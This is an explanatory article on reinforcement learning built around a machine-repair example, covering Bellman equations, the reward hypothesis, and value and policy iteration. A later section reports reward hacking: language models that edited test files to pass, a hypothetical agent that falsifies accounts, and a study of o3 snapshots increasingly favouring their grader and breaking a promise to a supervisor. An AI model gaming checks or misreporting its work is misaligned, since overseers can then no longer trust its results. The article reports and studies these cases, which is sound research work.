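# Reinforcement learning for sequential decisions: learning the value of actions without a model of the dynamics

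## What a sequential decision problem is

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error what to do, guided by a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, use the name for a kind of problem, the methods that solve it and the research on both, and they say that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods causes a good deal of confusion. In this kind of problem, someone has to make a series of choices, each choice changes the circumstances of the next, and what matters is the total reward over the whole series.

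A small example has all the parts of a sequential decision problem. A workshop owns one machine, which is either good or worn, and each period somebody decides whether to run it or repair it. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns 2, and it stays worn. A repair costs 4 whatever the machine's condition, takes the whole period, and guarantees a good machine at the start of the next.

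| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 10 | good ½, worn ½ |
| good | repair | −4 | good |
| worn | run | 2 | worn |
| worn | repair | −4 | good |

Economists have worked on problems of this kind for decades. Rawat (2026) uses a very similar example throughout *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, in which a maintenance manager decides whether to keep or replace a bus engine with low or high mileage. Rawat traces the example to John Rust's 1987 work on engine replacement.

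### The parts and their names

The agent is whatever makes the choices, which here is the program that picks run or repair. Everything else is the environment. Sutton and Barto draw the line between the two at the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. The agent may know the exact price of a repair, but it cannot change the price, so the price belongs to the environment. The calculation that turns a period's output into a reward also belongs to the environment, because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could change the reward at will would no longer have a task to solve.

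At each time step, the agent observes the state (good or worn), takes an action (run or repair) and receives a reward, which is always a single number. The environment then moves to the next state, and the process repeats. A time step is the interval between one decision and the next, which need not be an hour or a day. The last column of the table gives the transition dynamics, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For example, P(worn | good, run) = ½ and P(good | worn, repair) = 1. The dynamics and rewards together make up the model of the environment. Anyone who has the table can work out the best behaviour by hand, but a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't have it and sees only what happens when it acts.

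States, actions, dynamics, rewards and a discount factor (introduced below) make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. The Markov condition is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto usefully treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. If a machine repaired five times wore out faster than one repaired once, the label "good" would omit relevant information, and the two-state description would break the condition. Adding the number of past repairs to the state restores the condition but makes the table longer.

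A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, possibly at random. With two states and two actions in each, there are four deterministic policies. Two of them repair a good machine, and since a repaired machine is good, they then repair it every period at a cost of 4 each time. Of the two policies worth comparing, one always runs the machine, and the other runs it when it is good and repairs it when it is worn.

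The comparison needs one number for each policy. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by the discount factor γ to the power k:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the repair problem, γ is 0.8, so a reward of 10 next period counts as 8 today, and a reward of 10 ten periods from now counts as about 1.07.

One reason for discounting is that the workshop has no closing date. Without a discount, any policy that makes money on average would have an infinite return, so returns could not be used to compare these policies. With γ at 0.8, a reward of 1 in every period has a return of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a more concrete interpretation, in which the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum if the workshop has a one-in-five chance of shutting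 down after every period. Rawat points out that economists treat the discount factor as a fact about somebody's patience, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. The difference matters because γ can determine which policy is best.

### What the two policies are worth

Always running takes the larger immediate reward in each state, since 10 and 2 both beat −4. From a worn machine it earns 2 for ever, which is worth 2 × 5 = 10. From a good machine, write v for the expected return. The first period brings 10. After that the machine is either still good, in which case the rest is worth v, or worn, in which case the rest is worth 10. So

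v = 10 + 0.8(½v + ½ × 10),

which gives v = 23.3. (An equation of this kind, which sets a value equal to the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, is a Bellman equation.)

Now repair the machine whenever it is worn. Write g for the expected return from good and w for the expected return from worn:

g = 10 + 0.8(½g + ½w)

w = −4 + 0.8g

Putting the second line into the first leaves 0.28g = 8.4, so g = 30 and w = 20.

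Repairing doubles the value of a worn machine, although no action in the table has a lower immediate reward. In the period of the repair, the workshop is 6 worse off than if it had kept running the worn machine, because it pays 4 and forgoes 2. In the next period it runs a good machine and collects 10, discounted to 8, while a workshop that kept running the worn machine collects 2, discounted to 1.6. The workshop that repaired is now ahead, with a total of 4 against 3.6, and it also does better on average in every later period.

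If the workshop otherwise always runs the machine, a good machine is worth 8/(1 − γ/2) more than a worn one. A repair costs 6 now and gains that difference one period later, so it is worthwhile when 8γ/(1 − γ/2) is more than 6, which happens when γ is above 6/11, or about 0.55. A workshop with γ at 0.5 should keep running a worn machine without repairing it. Barto, in an article also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that an agent often has to give up reward now to get more later, because its actions influence the next state as well as the next reward.

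The same delay makes the problem hard to learn. Suppose a workshop trying out different actions receives rewards of 10, 10, 2, 2, −4, 10, 2, where the −4 comes from a repair. A learner that credited each reward to the action just before it would rate the repair as the worst action, though the next reward of 10 was possible only because of the repair. Researchers call the problem of sharing out credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it the credit assignment problem, and they usually trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines it as the problem of working out, from limited experience, how much an action affected what happened later. Its smallest example is an agent that makes a choice at every step, although only the first choice determines whether the reward ever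 comes.

The limit on experience matters because the same decision can turn out differently by chance. After a repair, the machine always gives one good period, and half the time it gives only one. A learner that had seen one such repair would rate repairing barely ahead of carrying on, at 4 against 3.6. One repair in sixteen brings five good periods or more, and a learner that had seen one repair with exactly five would rate repairing at 22.9 against 7.4 for carrying on.

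### Supervised learning and bandits

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labeled with the correct answers and applies what it learns to new cases. The repair problem would be supervised if an engineer provided a thousand descriptions of machines, each labeled "run" or "repair". The agent has no such labels. When it runs a worn machine and receives a reward of 2, it cannot tell from that number that a better action was available. As Barto explains, the reward evaluates the action taken but does not indicate which action was best.

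The agent's choices also determine its data. If it always runs the machine, the machine stays good for two periods on average, and after that every entry in the agent's log is the same (worn, run, 2). However many of these entries it collects, it learns nothing about what a repair does. So the agent has to spend some of its time on actions that look worse, and weigh what it might learn against the reward it gives up. Supervised learning from a fixed set of examples has no such conflict, though Barto allows that one can arise when the learner helps choose the examples.

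In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", the agent chooses by trial and error among several actions with unknown average payoffs, but its choice does not affect the situation it faces next. In a contextual bandit, the agent first sees something about the situation, such as who is visiting a web page, but its action still does not affect which situation comes next.

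The repair problem becomes a contextual bandit if a dispatcher sends the workshop a random machine each morning, good or worn, regardless of what the workshop did the day before. The rewards are the same, but running is now the best action in both states, because a repaired machine goes to somebody else. Repairing a worn machine was therefore the best action in the original problem only because of the transition dynamics.

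Whether a real problem is a bandit is often a matter of judgement. In Rawat's example of film recommendation, a company can treat each visit as a separate bandit round, with a click as the reward, but users explore the catalogue and their tastes change as they do. The bandit description leaves that out, and Rawat calls this omission the modeller's choice, not a fact about the world.

### When the agent cannot see the state

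Everything so far assumes that the agent can see whether the machine is worn, which can be hard to tell in a real workshop. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, used machine maintenance to illustrate a system whose internal state the controller never sees directly. The controller sees only outputs that are probabilistically related to that state. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

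Suppose that the workshop's accounts arrive too late to be useful, and that the agent can look at one sample part before each decision. A good machine makes a faulty part one time in ten, and a worn machine one time in two. If the agent sees a faulty part just after repairing the machine, the machine is certainly good. If it has run the machine once since the repair, the chance that the machine was still good was ½ before the part came out. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of evidence, lowers that chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 1/6. A policy that reacts only to the latest part must choose the same action in both cases, so the agent needs a memory. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about a robot that, without a memory, would have to do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike.

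The agent's belief state is the probability that the machine is good, updated after every action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that no further detail about earlier actions and observations would improve this estimate. Beliefs therefore satisfy the Markov condition, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with beliefs for states. But the original problem had only two states, while a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so a table can't have a row for every state.

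Partial observability also makes the best policies less intuitive. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) describes a two-state machine that can be left running, inspected or repaired. It reports a result by Ross for the case where inspecting the machine reveals its true state and leaving it running reveals nothing. As the probability that the machine is bad rises, the best policy can pass through four regions: leave it running, inspect it, leave it running again without inspecting, and repair it. One would expect only three, with inspection followed directly by repair. When observations are imperfect, the best policy usually lacks even this much structure.

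Updating a belief requires the transition probabilities and the probability of each observation in each state, which an agent without a model lacks. Such an agent has to use the raw history, or some summary of it, as its state. Model-free methods do without an explicit model, but Rawat stresses that they still rely on assumptions, because the state has to contain whatever is needed to predict what comes next.

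### Three claims

Value-based reinforcement learning estimates action values. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy.

One assumption is that a designer can state a goal as a reward, a single number at each step. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis, and it is easy to accept for a workshop whose goal is to make money.

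An agent may be able to learn good actions without ever knowing the dynamics. Barto's reason for hoping so is that an agent with the action values of the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest value, without predicting what that action will do. This does not show whether the agent can learn those values from a log like the workshop's, with its delays and luck.

The last claim is about the size of the problem. The repair problem has four action values, one for each pair of state and action, and an agent could try each pair hundreds of times. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and no program will ever meet more than a tiny fraction of them. The program has to apply what it learns from those positions to the rest, using a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are positions and a practical amount of computation. Sutton and Barto's example is Gerry Tesauro's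 backgammon program of the 1990s, which did this with a neural network and eventually played better than the best human players.

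## Can every goal be stated as a reward?

A workshop that wants to make money can use its profit as the reward. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward, a single number that the agent receives at each step.

The hypothesis is worded too loosely to prove or refute. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues gave each phrase an exact meaning so that they could work out which goals it holds for.

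In one account, a goal is a ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions such as good, run, worn, repair. Because chance affects what happens, the ranking also has to cover lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of one history or another. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, it always produces the better lottery. This rules out some things that people might call goals, such as wanting the agent to behave well in a state it will never reach. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same histories, so neither can be better.

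The "received" number can come from the agent's own observations or from a designer who sees more than the agent. The "cumulative sum" includes a discount factor, which Bowling and colleagues allow to vary with what has just happened. A discount of 1 throughout gives a plain total, a constant 0.8 gives the workshop's return, and a discount of 0 ends an episode. "Expected value" means that only the average counts, however much the results vary.

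They read the remaining phrase, "can be well thought of as", as a claim that some reward ranks policies exactly as the goal does. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because such a reward may exist even if no designer could find it and no agent could learn from it in a reasonable time.

### Five conditions on a goal

Write t for one transition (an observation and the action that follows it), h for a history, and t·h for the transition followed by the history. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal satisfies five axioms if and only if there are a reward r, a discount γ between 0 and 1 and a utility u, a number for the worth of each history, such that

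u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where higher utility always means a better history and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes. They have also published a formal version for the proof checker Lean. In the repair problem, repairing a worn machine and then running it once has a utility of −4 + 0.8 × 10 = 4.

The first four axioms come from the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

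**Completeness** requires that, of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that some values have no common measure, and ask how anyone would put a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two job offers will take whichever one adds ten dollars, but someone who can't compare a career in law with one in music still can't after ten dollars is added to one of them. A defender can reply that the agent has to do something, so a designer who declines to rank two outcomes leaves the choice to accident. I would count that as a reason to make a ranking, but it doesn't show that the designer already had one. Bowling and colleagues note that the economist Robert Aumann worked out a theory without this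 axiom in 1962.

**Transitivity** means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Sensible-looking rules can break this, such as choosing between two workshop machines by which one wins on at least two of price, speed and noise.

| Machine | Price | Speed | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | best | second | worst |
| Y | worst | best | second |
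| Z | second | worst | best |

An owner might prefer machine Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Few people want to defend a goal like that, and the standard reply is that the owner would pay a little for each swap, from X to Y, Y to Z, and Z back to X, and end up with the original machine and less money.

**Independence.** If A is better than B, then a gamble that yields A or C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A. Some kinds of risk aversion violate this axiom. Many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, so the axiom requires the same choice in both. The economist Maurice Allais made a pattern of this kind famous in 1953. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the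 axiom by imagining that the 25% draw has already happened and nobody has seen the result. The choice matters only if the draw went well, and in that case the person faces the first pair and should choose as before.

That reply is strong, but it doesn't convince everybody. Someone may feel that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain $30 than after a long shot. Ordinary caution, however, doesn't violate the axiom. A person who values a second thousand dollars less than the first will refuse even bets on a thousand dollars and still satisfy independence.

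**Continuity** requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner who puts safety absolutely first violates this. Suppose A is a large profit, B a small profit, and C a fatal accident. This owner prefers a certain A to B, but prefers B to any gamble with a chance of C, however small, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. It is hard to find anyone who lives by this ranking, though, since even sending somebody out for sandwiches means accepting a tiny risk of a fatal road accident for a small gain.

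**Temporal γ-indifference** is the new axiom, and it lets us write a utility for whole histories as a sum of rewards. It requires that putting the same transition t in front of any two histories A and B multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). Bowling and colleagues state it without utility numbers, as indifference between two lotteries. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1+γ) and B otherwise, and the other gives t·B with the same probability and A otherwise.

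In the repair problem, let A be one period of running a good machine, worth 10, let B be a needless repair of a good machine, worth −4, and let t be the repair of a worn machine. Then t·A, the repair followed by A, is worth 4, and t·B is worth −7.2. The first lottery gives t·A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9, so it is worth (5 × 4 − 4 × 4)/9 = 4/9. The second gives t·B with probability 5/9 and A with probability 4/9, so it is worth (−5 × 7.2 + 4 × 10)/9, which is also 4/9.

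The main step of the proof is to set the utility of the empty history to 0, define r(t) as the utility of t on its own, and substitute the empty history for B. The indifference then becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), the equation in the theorem.

Goals that depend on the order of events can break this axiom. Suppose a workshop earns s from shipping a part, pays c to inspect one, and would rather inspect and then ship than ship and then inspect. Because the discount is at most 1, inspecting first is worth at most s − c and shipping first is worth at least s − c. So no reward and discount can rank inspecting first above shipping first. The designer can fix this by including in the observations whether a part has passed inspection. Shipping an inspected part and shipping an uninspected one are then different transitions, and they can have different rewards.

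Bowling and colleagues treat a penalty on variance in the same way. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to receive 0 or 1, and the goal is the average total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first amount always gives a total of 1 and so scores 1, but the agent must remember the first amount. They trace the difficulty to the fifth axiom and remove it by adding the first amount to the state. I think this understates the problem, because the same penalty also violates independence. It ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0, but a certain 0 above an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Remembering the first amount lets the agent carry out the best plan, but no expected sum of rewards can reproduce that ranking.

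A more general objection is that people's choices often violate the classical axioms, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues answer that stating a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would keep reward as one language for goals, but they ask designers to notice what they give up when they state a goal as a reward.

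### A task that no reward expresses

The fifth axiom matters most in practice, because designers usually write Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied whether Alice, who has a task in mind, can write a Markov reward that conveys it to Bob, a learner who maximises whatever reward he receives. Alice can describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories.

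Their smallest cases have two states and two actions. In the workshop, the states could be alternating day and night shifts, and Bob's actions could be running the machine slow or fast. Alice accepts any policy except running it fast on both shifts, which would overheat the machine. Because the shifts alternate whatever Bob does, each policy's return is its total reward from the day shifts, D, plus its total reward from the night shifts, N.

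| Day | Night | Acceptable | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | yes | D(slow) + N(slow) |
| slow | fast | yes | D(slow) + N(fast) |
| fast | slow | yes | D(fast) + N(slow) |
| fast | fast | no | D(fast) + N(fast) |

Alice wants the three acceptable policies to be equally good. Making the top two rows equal requires N(slow) = N(fast), and making the first and third rows equal requires D(slow) = D(fast). The last row then equals the others, so the one policy Alice ruled out is also optimal.

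She can get part of what she wants by giving up the tie. If each slow shift pays 1 and each fast shift pays 0, with γ at 0.8 and a day shift first, the four returns are 5, 2.8, 2.2 and 0. Every acceptable policy now beats the bad one. But Bob maximises return, so he will run slow on every shift, and the workshop will lose output that Alice did not want to lose.

For some tasks, even this much is impossible. Suppose Alice wants exactly one fast shift in each pair. The returns of the two policies she accepts add up to the same total as the returns of the two she rejects, so the accepted policies can't both have higher returns than both rejected ones.

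To check whether such tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets with a Markov reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. The method needs an exact description of Bob's environment, and they showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the 2021 theorem as if every environment contained an inexpressible task, but the original proof shows only that some do.

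The result does not apply to rewards that depend on history. Suppose Alice gives a reward of 1 for every shift, except that a fast shift straight after another fast shift earns nothing. The three acceptable policies now all have a return of 5, and running fast on every shift has a return of 1. In general, any goal that satisfies the four classical axioms can be stated as a history-dependent reward, because Alice can set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the total change in utility.

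Bob now has to remember the speed of the previous shift, so he has four states instead of two. If he can see only whether it is day or night, the same action in what looks like the same state will give a reward of 1 on some days and 0 on others, for no reason he can detect. One extra fact is enough here, but a goal may depend on everything that has happened so far. With two observations and two actions, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps, and an agent that treats each of them separately will hardly ever see the same one twice. That is why Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are reasonable to learn from.

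Abel and Ho list ways of stating goals that express more than a Markov reward does, including constraints, average reward and temporal logic (formulas about what must happen before, after or until something else).

### Reward and intelligence

In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), Sutton and three other researchers made a bolder claim. They proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to see, remember, climb and deal with other squirrels, and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs a comparable range of abilities. On this view, nobody has to design a separate objective for each ability.

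Alice's difficulties don't refute this, because the squirrel needs only one reward that is demanding enough, while the reward hypothesis concerns every goal anyone might have.

One reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, accepts that reward is important but argues that some aspects of intelligence call for several separate rewards instead of a single number. Bowling and colleagues discuss the same worry with the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. One number is enough if the owner has an exchange rate between these goals, such as how much energy a minute is worth. A limit is harder to handle. Suppose a workshop wants the highest expected profit with, on average, at most one late order. Plan A earns 4 with no late orders, and plan B earns 10 with two, so the workshop chooses A. Now suppose there is an even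 chance that a holiday will close the workshop, with no profit and no late orders. Plan A then earns 2 on average with no late orders, and plan B earns 5 on average with one late order, so the workshop chooses B because it is now within the limit.

Its preference has reversed because of an event that has nothing to do with either plan, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different example. The defender again answers by imagining that the coin has already been tossed. An owner who chose B and then found the workshop open would have a plan that breaks the limit, and would want to switch. I think this is a good argument against limits on averages. It has less force against somebody who thinks that safety and punctuality have no exchange rate, because that person is disputing completeness or continuity.

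Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, learning, language or social intelligence at all. Glukhov traces the idea to the self-interested "economic man" of political economy and sees a large overlap with radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement.

### The goal, the signal and the agent's aim

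Even when a suitable reward exists, a designer can write down the wrong one. An agent trained on the right reward can also end up pursuing something other than the designer's goal.

The AI safety group Redwood Research trained two language models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using a reward that did not fully capture the goal. The reward depended on whether the code passed automatic tests, and nobody supervised how it passed. Both models learned to edit the test files, so the tests passed and the models collected the reward without completing the tasks. The reward came from the environment, but the agent could edit the files that determined it.

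Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe such cases with two reward functions, the designer's true one and the proxy that the agent optimises. They say that most known examples are harmless and can usually be fixed by changing the proxy, but they worry about far more capable agents. A robot with random settings falls over and does no damage, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to get it. They prove that, under conditions they regard as natural, optimising a fixed reward for outcomes leads to disaster unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want, and that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids this. The condition most open to question is the assumption that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless to the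 designer.

An agent can also learn to pursue something other than what its reward measures. In a well-known case from 2022, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through each level. Running right had earned the reward in training, so the reward did not favor learning anything else.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this kind of separation is normal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and expects that training usually won't produce one. Turner reasons that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. Suppose somebody presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that it could press the button itself, nothing in its training has strengthened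 a tendency to do so. Turner adds that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it. For example, evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who want many other things.

The opposing argument is that whatever collects the most reward survives training, and an agent that aims at reward will collect a lot of it. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always goes along with reward, such as putting rubbish in bins.

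Turner later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that led to higher return. A value-based agent instead takes the action with the highest predicted return. Suppose the repair problem has a third action, in which the agent falsifies the accounts, records a reward of 12 and leaves the machine as it is. The agent already has the right values for the original problem, 30 for a good machine and 20 for a worn one. If it tries the new action once on a good machine, the predicted return is 12 + 0.8 × 30 = 36, which is higher than 30. From then on it falsifies the accounts every period, for a return of 60. By Turner's definition this agent is a reward optimizer.

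Two things qualify this. First, the agent has to try the action, and Turner points out that real agents do not try everything, so guarantees that assume they do mean little outside small problems. Second, the agent chooses actions using stored predictions. If its designers stop the learning and then change the reward, the agent will keep using the old predictions, whether or not any reward arrives. The clearest reward optimizer would be an agent that looks up the current reward rule and plans to maximise reward under it.

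Language models are trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original essay had missed this, that reinforcement learning might well strengthen thoughts about reward, and that the question was empirical.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models aim to please their grader, the automatic process that scores them. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please it behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. So the researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with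 the two preferences swapped. If each copy does more of what its documents say the grader rewards than the other copy does, the model is sensitive to what it has learned about the grader, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

Documents describing only the grader would not have been enough, because a model might have inferred that users want whatever the grader rewards. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been worse, because a model might have recognised the test.

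They first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but the user-pleasing model sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model. They then applied the method to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The documents concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader against users, leadership or (as a control) EU law more than early ones did. The models' preferences changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

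In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then got a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Promise broken, documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken, documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before it saw any documents. Nearly all of the change therefore came from documents about a grader that rewards honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late snapshot kept its promises when the grader rewarded doing so. A test of falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

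Højmark and colleagues also measured the two models from Redwood that had learned to edit tests. Editing tests doesn't by itself show that a model aims at reward, since it could have picked up one narrow trick. But on one question of programming style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for one of these models, compared with 33 for the same model without the training. For the other model, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

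This is evidence against the strong reading of Turner's essay, that reward plays little part in what trained models pursue. It doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, because the measure doesn't distinguish this from pleasing the grader as a means to something else. The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main task sets. The researchers also adjusted their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, so if it found nothing in another model, that would be weak evidence that the model does not seek reward.

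## Action values when the dynamics are known

Once a workshop has chosen a reward, it must work out which actions earn the most reward in the long run. If it has the full table of rewards and transition probabilities, it can calculate this without running or repairing a real machine. Researchers call this planning, and its classic methods are known as dynamic programming, a name the mathematician Richard Bellman gave them in the 1950s. Methods that learn without the table estimate the same long-run values.

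### State values and action values

The state-value function of a policy π, written Vπ(s), is the expected return from starting in state s and following π. The action-value function, Qπ(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. If the workshop always runs its machine, a worn machine has a value of 10. Repairing it once and then always running it has a value of −4 + 0.8 × 23.3 = 14.7.

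The return contains a smaller copy of itself:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

The part in brackets is the return from the next state. Averaging over the possible next states s′ gives the Bellman equation,

Vπ(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) Vπ(s′),

where a is the action that π takes in s. There is one such equation for each state, and when γ is below 1 they have exactly one solution between them. With some other action in place of π's own, the right-hand side gives Qπ(s,a).

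Write V* and Q* for the values under the best policy. That policy always takes the action with the highest value, so V*(s) is the largest of the numbers Q*(s,a), and

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) max Q*(s′,a′),

with the maximum over the next action a′. This is the Bellman optimality equation. It doesn't refer to any particular policy, so a planner can solve it before knowing which policy is best. In the repair problem, V* is 30 for a good machine and 20 for a worn one, and the action values are:

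| State | Run | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| good | 10 + 0.8(½ × 30 + ½ × 20) = 30 | −4 + 0.8 × 30 = 20 |
| worn | 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 | −4 + 0.8 × 30 = 20 |

Running a worn machine is worth 18 here if the workshop repairs it in the next period, but only 10 if the workshop never repairs anything. Putting off a repair by one period therefore lowers the value by 2.

Rawat gives a short proof that no policy can beat V*, even one that acts at random or remembers the whole past. By the optimality equation, V* in any state is at least the reward for whatever action the policy takes plus the discounted average of V* in the next state. Applying this bound n times shows that V* is at least the policy's expected discounted reward over n steps, plus a remainder multiplied by γⁿ, which vanishes as n grows. If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q*, each inequality becomes an equality, so its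 value is exactly V*.

### Value iteration

A planner could work out the value of every policy and pick the best. That is easy with two states, but twenty states with two actions each already have more than a million deterministic policies. Value iteration avoids the list. It starts from any guess at the state values, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, and uses the result as the next guess. Starting from zero, the first three rounds for the repair problem are:

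| Round | Good: run | Good: repair | Worn: run | Worn: repair | New values (good, worn) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | | 0, 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | −4 | 2 | −4 | 10, 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 14.8, 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 17.52 | 7.84 | 5.2 | 7.84 | 17.52, 7.84 | 12.48 |

The values after k rounds are the best expected returns for a workshop that will close after k periods. With one period left, a repair isn't worth its cost. With two left, repairing is slightly better than the alternative, at 4 against 3.6. Repairing therefore becomes the preferred action in the second round and remains so. The policy is already optimal at that point, although the estimate for a worn machine is only a fifth of the true value. It takes 35 rounds to bring both values within 0.01 of the true ones.

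### Why the error shrinks

Suppose two runs of value iteration start from value estimates that differ by at most d in any state. For a given action, both runs use the same reward and transition probabilities, so their average next-state values differ by at most d, or γd after discounting. Choosing the best action can't widen this gap. If the first run's best action has value x, the same action has value at least x − γd in the second run, whose own best action is at least as good. The same argument applies with the runs swapped, so after one round their estimates differ by at most γd in any state.

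If the second planner starts from V*, which the update leaves unchanged, the first planner's largest error must fall to at most γ times its previous value in every round. An update with this property is called a contraction. In the repair problem, the largest error can be at most 24, 19.2 and 15.36 in the first three rounds, and the actual values are 20, 16 and 12.48. Only the largest error is guaranteed to shrink this fast. In the second round, the error for the worn machine goes from 18 to 16, a factor of 0.89.

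The same argument shows that the optimality equation has only one solution, because the gap between two solutions would have to be no more than γ times itself. It also shows why convergence slows as γ approaches 1. By Rawat's figures, cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 44 rounds when γ is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. At γ = 1 the argument guarantees nothing, and convergence depends on another condition, such as every episode ending.

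### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, alternates between two steps. In the evaluation step, the planner solves the Bellman equation for the current policy. In the improvement step, the planner changes the policy to choose the action with the highest Qπ in every state.

The process can start from a poor policy for the workshop, which repairs the machine in every period. Both states then have a value of −4 × 5 = −20. Running the machine once before returning to this policy is worth 10 − 16 = −6 if the machine is good and 2 − 16 = −14 if it is worn, so the improved policy always runs it. The values under that policy are 23.3 for a good machine and 10 for a worn one. Repairing a worn machine is now worth 14.7, compared with 10 for running it, so the next policy repairs worn machines and runs good ones. Its values are 30 and 20, and the process stops because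 no change of action improves on them.

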